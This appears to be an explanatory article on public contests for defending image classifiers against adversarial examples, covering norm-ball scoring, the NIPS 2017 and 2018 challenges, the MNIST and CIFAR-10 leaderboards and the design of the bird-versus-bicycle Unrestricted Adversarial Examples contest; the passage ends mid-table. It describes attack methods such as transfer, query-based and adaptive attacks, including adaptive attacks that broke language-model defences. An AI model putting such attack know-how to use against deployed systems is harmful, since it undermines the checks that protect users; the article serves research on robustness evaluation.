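# Public contests for defences against adversarial examples beyond independent random inputs

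## What does it mean to attack a classifier beyond independent random inputs?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs of road signs into stop signs, yield signs and speed limits. Most modern classifiers learn from labelled examples, and their developers judge them by how often they err on new examples of the same kind. That error rate is a poor predictor of how a classifier performs when someone is trying to make it fail. Since 2017, researchers have organised public contests that test classifiers on inputs attackers built to fool them. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed an unusually open contest, in which attackers may submit any image as long as people agree on what it shows.

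### Training, testing and the i.i.d. assumptions

*Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) uses road signs to explain how a classifier is made. Developers first pick an architecture, the general form of a mathematical function $f$ with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm then sets the parameters so that $f$ makes as few errors as possible on a training set, a large collection of pictures with their correct labels. The trained function divides the space of all possible pictures into regions, one or more for each class, and the borders between regions are its decision boundaries. These learned boundaries only approximate the true ones, and the classifier mislabels pictures that fall between the two.

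To find out how often this happens, developers run the classifier on a test set, labelled examples that played no part in the training. The share it gets right is its accuracy and the share it gets wrong is its error rate. For the error rate to say anything about future inputs, two conditions have to hold, and statisticians abbreviate them as i.i.d., "independent and identically distributed". Every input, in training, testing and later use, must come from the same probability distribution, and no input may depend on any other. If $p_{\text{data}}$ stands for that distribution, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its true label, the error rate that the test set estimates is

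$$r = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\big],$$

where the bracket equals 1 when the classifier errs and 0 when it does not, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws.

Machine learning does very well under these conditions. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture to a security workshop, Goodfellow (2018) said that it reached human-level scores on several benchmarks in about 2013. Before then, classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary data that few people were interested in provoking mistakes deliberately. He also warned that benchmark pictures tend to be tidy, and gave the example of a phone photo he had taken of an apple in a mesh bag. His family could tell it was fruit and guessed apple, but a leading vision model tagged it only as "material".

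That failure occurred without an attack. An attacker can do worse, and Goodfellow's lecture distinguishes two ways of doing so, one for each condition.

Inputs stop being identically distributed when the attacker picks unusual ones. Goodfellow's example is a stop sign that researchers altered to make a vision model misread it. Such signs are so rare on real roads that a random test set will almost never contain one, and the measured error rate therefore doesn't show how often the model misreads them.

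Inputs stop being independent when the attacker uses what he has already seen. He can search for one input that causes a mistake and then send it every time, a tactic that Goodfellow calls the test set attack. Each picture he sends may be ordinary even though the sequence is abnormal. An error rate of 1% means that the classifier gets one random picture in a hundred wrong, but an attacker who has found one of those pictures can keep sending it. Goodfellow later complained in *A Research Agenda* (2019) that research had dealt almost entirely with unusual inputs and had neglected these correlated attacks.

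### What counts as an adversarial example

The term "adversarial example" comes from a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found that changes too small for a person to notice could reliably alter a classifier's answer. Battista Biggio and colleagues had published related attacks slightly earlier. In the best-known demonstration, the attacker adds a faint, carefully calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the classifier labels it a gibbon with high confidence. Because of this history, many papers still use the term only for slightly altered pictures.

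Goodfellow, who coined the term, now prefers a broader definition that he and his co-authors introduced in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017). An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. Goodfellow drew three consequences from this definition in his lecture. First, the input need not be a small change to anything. The apple in its bag qualifies because he deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. Second, the model's output is judged against the correct answer, and human perception is only the best available approximation to that answer, since people fall for optical illusions too. Third, the attempt need not succeed. If only successful attempts counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition and no defence could improve it.

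The definition covers inputs that arrive while the model is in use. It excludes corrupting the training data and copying a model by querying it, which are different attacks with their own literatures.

### The norm ball, a way to carry labels to new inputs

Such a broad definition makes measurement difficult. Scoring a classifier on an input requires knowing the right label, and for an arbitrary image from an attacker, a person has to look at it. Goodfellow notes that this is slow and expensive. Most research has therefore started with a test picture $x$ whose label $y$ people have already supplied, and let the attacker add a perturbation $\eta$, a list of changes to the pixel values, whose size must not exceed some limit $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is small enough that no such change could turn one class into another, every picture within that distance also has the label $y$, and a computer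 can do the scoring alone. The set of permitted pictures is called a norm ball, after "norm", the mathematical term for a measure of size. Its purpose is label propagation, which means extending a known label to nearby points that nobody has labelled.

The size of a perturbation $\eta$ is usually measured with the $L^\infty$ norm, $\|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i|$, which is the largest change to any single pixel. Goodfellow illustrated the reason with handwritten digits whose pixels range from 0 to 1. Under the $L^2$ norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, the closest pair of different digits was a 4 and a 9 at a distance of 2.83. A 4 with random noise added, still plainly a 4, was 4.8 from the clean original. An $L^2$ ball large enough to contain the noisy 4 would also reach a 9, so the images in it could not all be assumed to be 4s. Under the $L^\infty$ norm, the noise measured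 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart, so a ball can contain the noisy 4 without reaching a different digit.

Goodfellow would like $\epsilon$ to be as large as the labels allow, because a larger ball tests the classifier on more of the possible inputs. If every input could be labelled, he would not restrict the attack to a ball at all. Readers often think a small $\epsilon$ means that the attack must be invisible, which he regards as a misconception.

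He also calls the arrangement a toy game, useful for basic research but irrelevant to most practical security. He had hoped that some simple method would win the toy game and also work outside it. Instead, the best defences came from training directly on the score, and they failed outside the ball. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a digit classifier by Madry and colleagues that many researchers had tried and failed to break within its $L^\infty$ ball of 0.3. One attack changed background pixels by any amount but left the digit legible, and the classifier had no resistance to it. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a straight line at a random angle across the picture and needed a median of six tries to find an error. Madry and colleagues had never promised resistance to either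 attack, and Gilmer and colleagues say the outcome was to be expected. Still, it shows that a good score inside the ball implies little about legible digits in general. Progress inside the ball has also been slow according to *Position* (2025), a paper mainly about language models that calls small perturbations a "toy" problem.

### An average wrapped around a worst case

The score that researchers compute with norm balls is the expectimax metric:

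$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{data}}}}_{\text{average over starting inputs}}\Big[\;\underbrace{\max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon}}_{\text{worst case over changes}}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\eta)\neq y\big]\Big]$$

For one starting picture, the bracket equals 1 if at least one change the attacker is permitted to make causes an error, and 0 otherwise. The expectation averages these values over starting pictures drawn at random from the data distribution. The name comes from "expectation" and "max".

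Goodfellow objects that the result is not truly a worst case, because chance picks the starting point. Where the attacker picks it, the average has no business in the formula, and what remains is

$$\max_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\eta)\neq y\big],$$

which equals 1 as soon as one mistake exists anywhere. Suppose a classifier resists every permitted change on 98 pictures out of 100. Its expectimax error is 2%. An attacker who may choose his picture starts from one of the other two and wins every time.

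The appropriate formula depends on the situation, and Goodfellow gives a case where the average is meaningful. An intruder tries to get past a face-recognition gate by wearing glasses with a misleading pattern on the frames. He has only his own face to start from, and each failed attempt risks arrest. The expectimax error is then roughly the share of people who could get in with suitable glasses, so a low error deters intruders. It deters them much less if they can buy the same system, test it at home and recruit someone whose face works.

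Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large model, so researchers run a search algorithm and report the errors it finds. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot point out that such a test gives only a lower bound on the failures, while security requires an upper bound. A weak search misses errors and so makes a weak defence look strong. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than reported. They suggest that readers treat an evaluation as incomplete if the defence appears to do better against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one, because the more powerful attacker could always have copied the weaker one.

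### Five degrees of freedom for the attacker

The norm ball may be only a toy model of what real attackers can do. Gilmer and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker chooses the starting input and by what the final input must still look like. They ask anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers for security reasons to name at least one real system to which those rules apply.

The strictest rule is *indistinguishable perturbation*, under which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only in ways that no human could detect. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service where an attacker would face this restriction and found no compelling example. The literature's favourite example is a stop sign altered so subtly that people still read it but self-driving cars fail to recognise it, yet a vandal who knows nothing about machine learning can cover the sign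 with a bag or knock it down, and either method works every time, in any light. Subtlety may give the attacker deniability, or more time before anybody notices, but if the subtle attack fails, he can still try an obvious one.

Under *content-preserving perturbation* the attacker again starts with an input he did not choose, but he may change it as much as he likes as long as he preserves the content. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that looks for copies, but the stream must still show the match or nobody will watch. Pirates crop the picture, put a large border around it or film a television screen, and their viewers willingly accept the damage because they are complicit.

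In the *non-suspicious input* setting, the attacker can make any input he wants, without starting from a given one, as long as a person would take it for genuine. One example is a voicemail or television advertisement that sounds innocent but makes a voice assistant unlock a home security system. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that this example assumes someone is in the room listening and the device does not confirm the command aloud. Their other example is more convincing. Several people banned from a facility want to get any one of the group past its cameras, while guards who do not know their faces watch for odd behaviour. Any member can wear any disguise that looks like an ordinary uncovered face.

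A *content-constrained input* only has to carry some payload and doesn't even have to look normal. A spammer, for example, can write any message that delivers the advertisement, or draw one from scratch as an image. Malware authors can likewise write any program that still does its damage.

*Unconstrained input* removes the last condition. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera, because nobody is there to find it strange. He still needs a physical object, but Gilmer and colleagues treat that requirement separately.

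The standard norm-ball game doesn't fit well anywhere on this scale. It is closest to indistinguishable perturbation, but shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see and still counts as a large change under the usual norms. Well over fifty papers had nevertheless adopted the game by 2018, many of them citing security as their motive. Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, added a note defending small perturbations as basic research that may bear on security later. The two positions are compatible if researchers are honest about whether they are doing basic research or security work. The contest of Brown and colleagues belongs with content-constrained input, because attackers may use any image that unmistakably shows a bird or a bicycle.

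### Access, abstention and who moves second

Attackers with the same freedom to choose inputs may know very different amounts about their target. In a *white-box* setting, the attacker has the model's code and parameters. He can calculate whether lightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, and adjust the picture accordingly. In a *black-box* setting, he can only send inputs and see outputs. Goodfellow remarks in his lecture that papers use "black box" inconsistently. In some the attacker sees the probability of every class, in others he sees only the predicted label, and in others he cannot query the target at all.

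Keeping a model secret gives it limited protection, because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool another. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that Goodfellow reproduces, the attackers built images to fool four image classifiers at once, then tested them on a fifth. The fifth labelled between 0% and 6% of the images correctly, depending on which model they held out. An attacker who can query the target can also train a substitute on its outputs and attack the substitute. To illustrate the underlying problem, OpenAI imagines a model that reports only its top label and hides its probabilities. The attacker can no longer use the probabilities to work out how to change each pixel, but the model still misclassifies every image it misclassified before.

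Some games also let the defender's model abstain, that is, decline to give a label. This is reasonable where a refusal does little harm; a spam filter, in Goodfellow's example, can treat any message on which it abstains as spam. A model that always abstained would never err, so a fair test also has to measure coverage, the share of inputs that get a label. Brown and colleagues penalise only confident mistakes, where the model does not abstain and gives a wrong label to an input about which all the human judges agree. Classifiers often report high confidence in blatant errors, so ignoring the model whenever its reported confidence is low would still miss many of them.

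The most important rule may be who moves first. If the attacker must commit first to a procedure for making inputs, and that procedure takes no account of the defender's model, it amounts to a fixed distribution. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the defender can collect samples from this distribution and train on them. The problem is then i.i.d. again, and machine learning is strong in that setting. Goodfellow's example is the text CAPTCHA, the distorted word that a website asks visitors to type to prove they are human. The people trying to fool the machine go first, and machines have been able to read such puzzles since 2013.

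The attacker has the advantage when the defender moves first. The defender publishes a model, and the attacker studies it and makes inputs that depend on its parameters. The defender has no fixed distribution to train on, because a different model would have led to different attacks. White-box testing always follows this order, even in papers that never mention it. Adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence using knowledge of how it works, have broken more than 50 defences from leading machine-learning venues, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also broke 12 recent defences for language models, most of them in over 90% of attempts, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

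Developers normally freeze a classifier's parameters at release, so they move first even if they don't intend to. An attacker who can then try repeatedly gains with every attempt. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes this imbalance for attacks on language models, where the attacker gradually learns where the defence's boundaries lie while the defence retains nothing from earlier attacks. Developers still have a good reason to freeze the model. Goodfellow points out that further training can easily ruin a working model, and that in 2019 nobody could verify in advance that a model that kept learning would stay reliable.

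## What did the first contests test, and what did they leave out?

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against, and they may miss the one that would break it. In a contest, independent teams who are trying to win choose the attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, regard a contest as weaker evidence than a mathematical proof, but a much better simulation of a real security situation than a defender's own tests. In the contests of 2017 and 2018, attackers made small changes to pictures the organisers had picked, and a defending model lost points whenever it failed to give a label.

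### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain, then an AI research group at Google, organised a competition for the 2017 meeting of NIPS, a machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The competition had three tracks: defences, non-targeted attacks and targeted attacks. Defences were programs that classified photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Non-targeted attacks altered photographs to make unknown classifiers give any wrong label, while targeted attacks aimed for one particular wrong label.

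For the final round, the organisers collected 5,000 new photographs, kept them secret and split them into batches of 100. For each batch, they randomly set the most an attack could change any pixel value to 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Attack programs received this limit with the batch and had 500 seconds to finish. The programs had no access to the defences and could not test pictures on them, so they had to rely on changes that fool many models at once.

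The organisers then ran every defence on every attack's pictures. If $A$ is the set of attacks, $N$ the number of photographs, $a(I_k)$ the version of photograph $k$ that attack $a$ produced and $y_k$ the true label, the score of a defence $d$ was its average accuracy:

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d(a(I_k))=y_k\big]$$

TsAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, beat 106 other defences with a score of 95.3%. Its program cleaned each picture before classifying it. To train the cleaning network, called a denoiser, the team distorted 20,000 ImageNet photographs with several known attacks and had the network predict the distortion, which the program could then subtract. A denoiser normally learns to reproduce the clean picture pixel by pixel. TsAIL got better results by comparing the outputs $f_l$ of one of a classifier's last layers, $l$, for the cleaned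 picture $\hat{x}$ and the original $x$. Training minimised the sum of the absolute differences between them, $\|f_l(\hat{x})-f_l(x)\|_1$.

TsAIL also won both attack tracks, using changes computed on its own models. A change computed in one step is often too weak, while one refined over many steps tends to depend on quirks of the attacker's own model. TsAIL added momentum, so each step combined the newest direction with a running average of earlier ones. Its non-targeted attack succeeded in 78.2% of cases, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' best baseline, and its targeted attack in 40.2%, compared with 20.0%.

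A high average did not mean that a defence resisted every attack. After the contest Kurakin and colleagues also worked out how accurate each defence had been against the single attack that hurt it most:

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TsAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| erko | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
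| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The scoring explains the gap, because no single attack could lower a defence's average accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. That limit follows from the winner's 691,044 points, which correspond to 95.3% of 5,000 photographs only if 145 attacks counted. The attack that fooled TsAIL on 88% of the photographs lowered its average by about 0.6 percentage points. Rafael Moraes had the best worst-case accuracy of all the entrants but finished 24th.

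Even the last column flatters the defences, because it holds the attacker to one method for all 5,000 photographs. A real attacker could try all the methods on each photograph and keep whichever worked. With $c_{a,k}=1$ if the defence labels photograph $k$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, the three ways of scoring always stand in this order:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\min_{a}c_{a,k}\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\min_{a}\sum_{k}c_{a,k}\;\le\;\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a}\sum_{k}c_{a,k}$$

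The left expression is the accuracy that corresponds to the expectimax metric, with the search limited to the attacks that teams entered. The middle expression is the worst-attack accuracy in the table. The contest ranked defences by the right expression, which is the most lenient.

Kurakin and colleagues warned in their report that denoising can work against attackers without access to the model but fails in the white-box setting, where attackers have full access. Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini confirmed this for TsAIL's denoiser in 2018, when they used existing white-box techniques to reduce the defended model's accuracy to 0%.

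### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges

Also in 2017, Aleksander Madry's group at MIT invited attacks on a single defence of its own. Madry, Makelov and colleagues' *mnist challenge* (2017) used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and allowed an attacker to change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their *cifar10 challenge* (2017) used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a limit of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each entry was an altered copy of the whole test set of 10,000 pictures, and its score was the model's accuracy on that copy.

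Both models came from adversarial training, in which an algorithm searches the norm ball around each training picture for a version on which the network has a high error, and the network then learns from that version. The algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the ball and takes many small steps that increase the error, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

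The organisers published the training code and the architecture but at first kept the trained weights secret. They also published a fingerprint of each weights file, so anyone could later check that they had not swapped the model. Entrants could not query the model directly, but the organisers sent back its predictions for each entry. After a few months they released the weights and opened a separate white-box leaderboard.

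On MNIST, the best black-box attack left the model with 92.76% accuracy. With the weights public, the organisers' strongest attack reduced this to 89.62% in November 2017. The best entry on the leaderboard, from August 2021, left 88.00%, so almost four years of outside attempts lowered accuracy by only another 1.62 points. Much of an attack's strength depended on how many starting points it tried. The organisers' PGD attack left 92.52% accuracy with one starting point per picture and 89.62% with 50.

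The CIFAR-10 model was much weaker than the MNIST model. The best black-box attack reduced its accuracy to 63.39%. This was one of the organisers' own attacks, as no outside team's attack made the black-box list. A similar attack with access to the weights reduced accuracy to 47.04%, and by August 2018 Tianhang Zheng had lowered that to 44.71%. The paper behind both models, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), calls the MNIST networks very robust but acknowledges that the CIFAR-10 experiments had not reached the same level.

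The MNIST defence held up within the contest's limit on changes to each pixel, even against attackers who had the model's weights and years to work with, but it failed outside that limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit and used an attack that changes some pixels a lot while barely altering how the digit looks. Their images fooled the model even though they could not query it. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, concluded that even this toy dataset was far from solved. Together with Gilmer and colleagues' work on straight lines and altered backgrounds, these results suggest that the leaderboard tested resistance to only one kind of change, though very thoroughly.

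### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

For the 2018 conference, researchers at the University of Tübingen and elsewhere designed a contest in which attackers could study their targets. Their proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), argues that the 2017 format was too easy on defenders, since a generic attack is much easier to resist than one aimed at a particular model. For each picture they had to attack, attackers could send the model up to 1,000 pictures of their own making, but they saw only the label it chose, not its probabilities or weights.

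The pictures belonged to 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with images of 64 by 64 pixels. Attackers had no fixed limit on their changes. They had to find the smallest change that produced an error, measured by the $L^2$ norm, and defenders tried to make that smallest change as large as possible. For a model $m$, a set of pictures $S$ and the five best attacks $A_5$, the score was

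$$\text{ModelScore}(m)=\operatorname*{median}_{s\in S}\;\min_{a\in A_5}\;\|s-\hat{s}_a(s,m)\|_2,$$

where $\hat{s}_a(s,m)$ is the altered picture that attack $a$ found. This improves on 2017 in one respect, because the minimum now applies to each picture separately and a defence gets no credit for resisting weak attacks. The median, however, ignores how badly a defence does on its weakest pictures. According to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018), the organisers entered a distance of zero for any picture that the model got wrong without an attack. A model could misclassify 40% of the clean pictures and still get a good score, provided that it was robust on the rest. Brendel and colleagues chose the median to keep outliers from distorting the ranking, which makes sense for comparing typical robustness. For security, the outliers are the pictures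 that an attacker would use.

*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2020), the organisers' report on the results by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, records well over 3,000 submissions, with 352 participants in the defence track, 96 in the untargeted attack track and 63 in the targeted attack track. The organisers tested programs against the current top five opponents throughout and updated those top fives in two development rounds, so each side could adapt to the other.

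A team from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Petuum won the defence track with a form of adversarial training called TRADES. It chooses the network $f$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\ell(f(X),Y)}_{\text{accuracy}}+\underbrace{\max_{X'\in B(X,\epsilon)}\ell(f(X),f(X'))/\lambda}_{\text{robustness}}\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is a measure of disagreement, $B(X,\epsilon)$ is the norm ball around a training picture $X$ with label $Y$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Madry's method trains the network to give the correct label to the attacked picture. The second term of TRADES instead penalises the network for answering differently on a picture and on its worst nearby version. The team trained three networks this way and combined their outputs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports that the entry beat the runner-up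 by 11.41% in mean distance, though the official ranking used the median.

The runners-up also relied on adversarial training. Team Wilson, in second place, mixed in attacks computed on other networks, and team JeromeR, in third, trained on the closest picture that caused an error rather than the most damaging one in the ball. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the runner-up in the targeted attack track, reports that denoisers were absent from the winners, although they had won the year before. The team behind that attack had noticed that denoisers filter out fine-grained noise, so it searched among smooth, large-scale patterns.

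JeromeR won the untargeted attack track with a method that used few queries for exploration. The team trained a set of its own models and used each to compute a promising direction in which to change the picture. It then queried the target to find how far the picture had to move in each direction before the label changed, kept the shortest move, and refined it with a random search along the decision boundary. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* (2018) lists the track's five best scores, which range from 1.600 to 2.293, so the fifth-best attack typically needed a change 43% larger than the best.

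The contest set no size of change below which a model had to classify correctly, so it is hard to say whether anyone "broke" the winning defences. Attackers found errors in all of them, but the size of the change needed varied. After the contest, Brendel and colleagues attacked the three winners with four white-box methods, which had full access to the weights. Only a small part of the defences' improvement over the baseline models carried over to this setting. With 1,000 queries and no access to the weights, the winning attacks came much closer to the white-box results than the baseline attacks had.

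### Rules against abstaining and changing models

The 2018 challenge required each classifier to be *stateless*, meaning that its answer could depend only on the current picture and not on earlier ones, and to handle one picture at a time. The classifier also had to be *deterministic*, always giving the same picture the same label, and to answer within 40 milliseconds on a specified graphics processor (GPU). If it returned no label for a legitimate picture, the organisers counted that picture as a successful attack.

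The requirements that models be stateless and deterministic together exclude dynamic models, whose decision rules change while they are in use. A model that learned from the pictures it received would break the statelessness rule. A model that switched decision rules every hour would break the determinism rule even if it had no memory, because the same picture could get two labels. The organisers tested whether a model's decisions depended on past inputs. Teams could submit improved models up to five times a day in each track, but they were replacing one fixed model with another between evaluations, so the model did not change while an attack made its 1,000 queries.

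The scoring also treated abstention as an error. If a model detects tampering in a picture at distance 2 from the original and gives no label, the contest records a successful attack at distance 2, just as it would for a wrong label. If the model gives no label for the original, the distance is zero. The 2017 competition similarly counted a missing label as a wrong one. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges each tested one fixed network that always gave a label.

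Most of these restrictions have a practical explanation. Brendel and colleagues required models to be stateless because a model with a memory could store the clean pictures it received before an attack, recognise the altered versions, and repeat the earlier labels. The contest's attackers had to start from those same pictures, so such a model would score very well without being any better at recognising objects.

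Requiring defences to be deterministic rules out another way to stop attacks without making the model more robust. Many attacks of this kind work by following the decision boundary, and a little random noise inside the model moves the boundary slightly at every query. Brown and colleagues show in a demonstration that this noise stops such an attack although the model is no more robust than before. Determinism also lets the organisers repeat a test and get the same result.

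The organisers limited models to 40 milliseconds per picture to keep computing costs down. Testing 100 attacks on 100 models with 200 pictures and 1,000 queries per picture would take two billion queries, or up to 925 days on one GPU at that speed. The organisers therefore started with 10 pictures, discarded the weaker half of the entries, doubled the number of pictures and repeated this until ten models and ten attacks remained, which reduced the total to at most 82 GPU-days. If each model could take a full second per picture, even this shorter procedure could need about 2,050 GPU-days. Even with the 40-millisecond limit, Amazon contributed $65,000 worth of computing.

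Brendel and colleagues give no separate reason for counting missing labels as errors. The rule keeps a model from avoiding attacks by crashing, and a score based only on distance has no obvious way to reward a justified refusal. To allow abstention, the organisers would also have had to measure coverage, the share of inputs a model labels, and set a minimum for it.

These rules are sensible for comparing how well fixed models recognise slightly altered pictures. They fit a real service less well, because its operator may log queries, notice that one account has sent a thousand nearly identical pictures, and pass doubtful cases to a person. A contest that forbids these measures cannot show whether they would help.

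The rules also restricted attackers. In each contest, the organisers picked the starting pictures and counted each one once. Attackers in 2018 could use the answer to one query to plan the next, so their inputs were not independent while they searched for a change to a picture. But once they had found a picture that reliably caused a mistake, they gained nothing by sending it again. The contests therefore gave no information about the test set attack.

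### How much of the space of images do norm balls cover?

Brown and colleagues support their case for unrestricted attacks with an estimate of how few images lie inside any norm ball around a test picture. They assume images of 229 by 229 pixels, or 52,441 pixels in all, each with 256 possible values. That makes $256^{52441}$ possible images. Around each test picture they put an $L^\infty$ ball with a limit of 16, the largest that the 2017 competition used, and they allow 32 values per pixel within it. With 40,152 test pictures whose balls hardly overlap, the share of all images that the balls cover is at most

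$$\frac{40152\cdot 32^{52441}}{256^{52441}}=40152\cdot 8^{-52441}.$$

Taking logarithms to base 10 gives $4.604-52441\times 0.90309\approx -47354$, so the share is about $10^{-47354}$. At least one electronic copy of the paper has $10^{-4494}$ here, possibly because of a file conversion error. The argument holds with either figure.

The calculation makes two simplifications. A limit of 16 in either direction allows 33 values per pixel, including the original, which makes the share about $10^{-46654}$. Colour pictures have three numbers per pixel, which reduces the share further, to about $10^{-139970}$.

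The estimate shows that testing inside norm balls covers almost none of the inputs a program could receive, and that collecting more test pictures will not change this. A million times as many pictures would only raise the exponent from $-47354$ to $-47348$. Much larger balls would not help either. Even if every pixel could take half of its 256 values, the balls would cover only about $10^{-15782}$ of all images, because the restriction compounds across 52,441 pixels.

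The estimate is much weaker evidence about security than its size suggests, because it counts every arrangement of pixels equally. Almost all of these arrangements look like television static, and no person would call them a bird or a bicycle, so they don't count in a contest where people must agree on the label. The useful figure would be the share of *recognisable* pictures that the balls cover, but nobody knows how to count those pictures. The estimate also doesn't measure how often a classifier errs outside the balls. The digits with a line drawn through them are better evidence on that point.

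## How was the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest designed?

The contests of 2017 and 2018 kept attackers close to pictures with known labels so that a computer could score the results. In September 2018 Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini, Chiyuan Zhang, Catherine Olsson and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain, with Paul Christiano of OpenAI, proposed a contest without that limit, in which people would judge what every attack image shows. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) gave the goal as classifiers that make no confident errors. The plan had two phases, a warm-up against a few fixed attacks and then the main contest between attackers and defenders. According to a November 2025 copy of the project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the main contest had still not begun, so its rules were untested in practice. The rules come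 mostly from a draft in an appendix to Brown and colleagues' paper, and they expected to change some details in response to comments.

### Birds, bicycles and a third answer

Brown and colleagues looked for a task with three properties. People had to be able to label any image an attacker might send. Existing machine-learning methods had to reach perfect accuracy on an ordinary i.i.d. test set, so that a failure in the contest would be due to the attack, not the task's difficulty. And the task had to be one that nobody could solve with a hand-written program. Reversing a string of letters, for example, is unambiguous, but a programmer can do it in one line. The organisers could have required entrants to use machine learning anyway, but they expected the best entries to use only enough of it to satisfy the rule.

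The organisers chose the task of telling birds from bicycles because people don't mix them up, whereas an ImageNet classifier may make the forgivable mistake of confusing two similar breeds of dog. They took pictures from OpenImages, a large public collection, and kept only those that several people unanimously called an obvious bird or an obvious bicycle. The resulting dataset has 30,000 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. The task covers any image, including those unlike the dataset.

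For each image, a model outputs "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and defenders may use any method to decide when it abstains. Brown and colleagues included abstention because a system that reports low confidence can often do something harmless instead of acting on a possible mistake. Their example is a home assistant that mishears a name and is about to text a sensitive message to the wrong person. If it reports low confidence in the name, it can ask its owner to confirm.

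Whether an error counts as a confident mistake depends on the judges as well as on the model. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to an image $x$, and let $h_1(x),\dots,h_m(x)$ be the verdicts of $m$ human judges, each of whom says "bird", "bicycle" or "invalid". If $\bar{y}$ stands for the other class, so that $\bar{y}$ is "bicycle" when $y$ is "bird", the model makes a confident mistake on $x$ when

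$$h_1(x)=\dots=h_m(x)=y\in\{\text{bird},\text{bicycle}\}\quad\text{and}\quad f(x)=\bar{y}.$$

A single image that meets this condition breaks the defence. A model counts as "confident" whenever it gives a label instead of abstaining, however low the probability it assigns to that label. Abstaining on an attack image carries no penalty, and Brown and colleagues explicitly accept a model that abstains on all of them.

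The definition also excludes the model's output on invalid images, so a model incurs no penalty for confidently labelling a bird riding a bicycle, or random noise, as "bird". The organisers set the task of deciding whether an image is an unambiguous bird, an unambiguous bicycle or neither, but the scoring does not test whether the model can identify the "neither" cases.

### From an attack image to a verdict

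An attacker can download a defence, test images on his own copy until it makes a mistake, such as labelling a 3D rendering of a heron "bicycle", and then upload the image to the organisers' server. Brown and Olsson allow photographs, 3D renderings, composites, the output of generative models and images made with any other technique. Each team may submit up to ten attacks a day, because people have to look at each one. To submit, a team needs either an email address that appears on a published research paper or permission from the review board, which consists of researchers who helped to organise the contest and cannot win its prizes.

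Late every Friday night, the organisers collect the week's attacks, publish them and send them to the judges, whom they call taskers. At least three judges examine each image. Each judge says whether it contains a bird and then whether it contains a bicycle, choosing from "definitely yes", "definitely no" and two answers for judges who are guessing. A judge who chooses "definitely yes" is also saying that they believe no other judge will say no. This wording should reveal doubts that a plain yes or no would hide, since a judge who is sure may still see how someone else could disagree.

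If a judge rules out one class and thinks the other may be present, he marks the pixels of the largest bird or bicycle and answers three more questions about it. The image is valid only if it passes every test:

| Test | What the judges' answers must show | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Definitely one class and definitely not the other, with toys and drawings included in both | A real bicycle with a cartoon bird on its bell |
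| Size | The largest bird or bicycle takes up at least half the image | A gull high in an empty sky |
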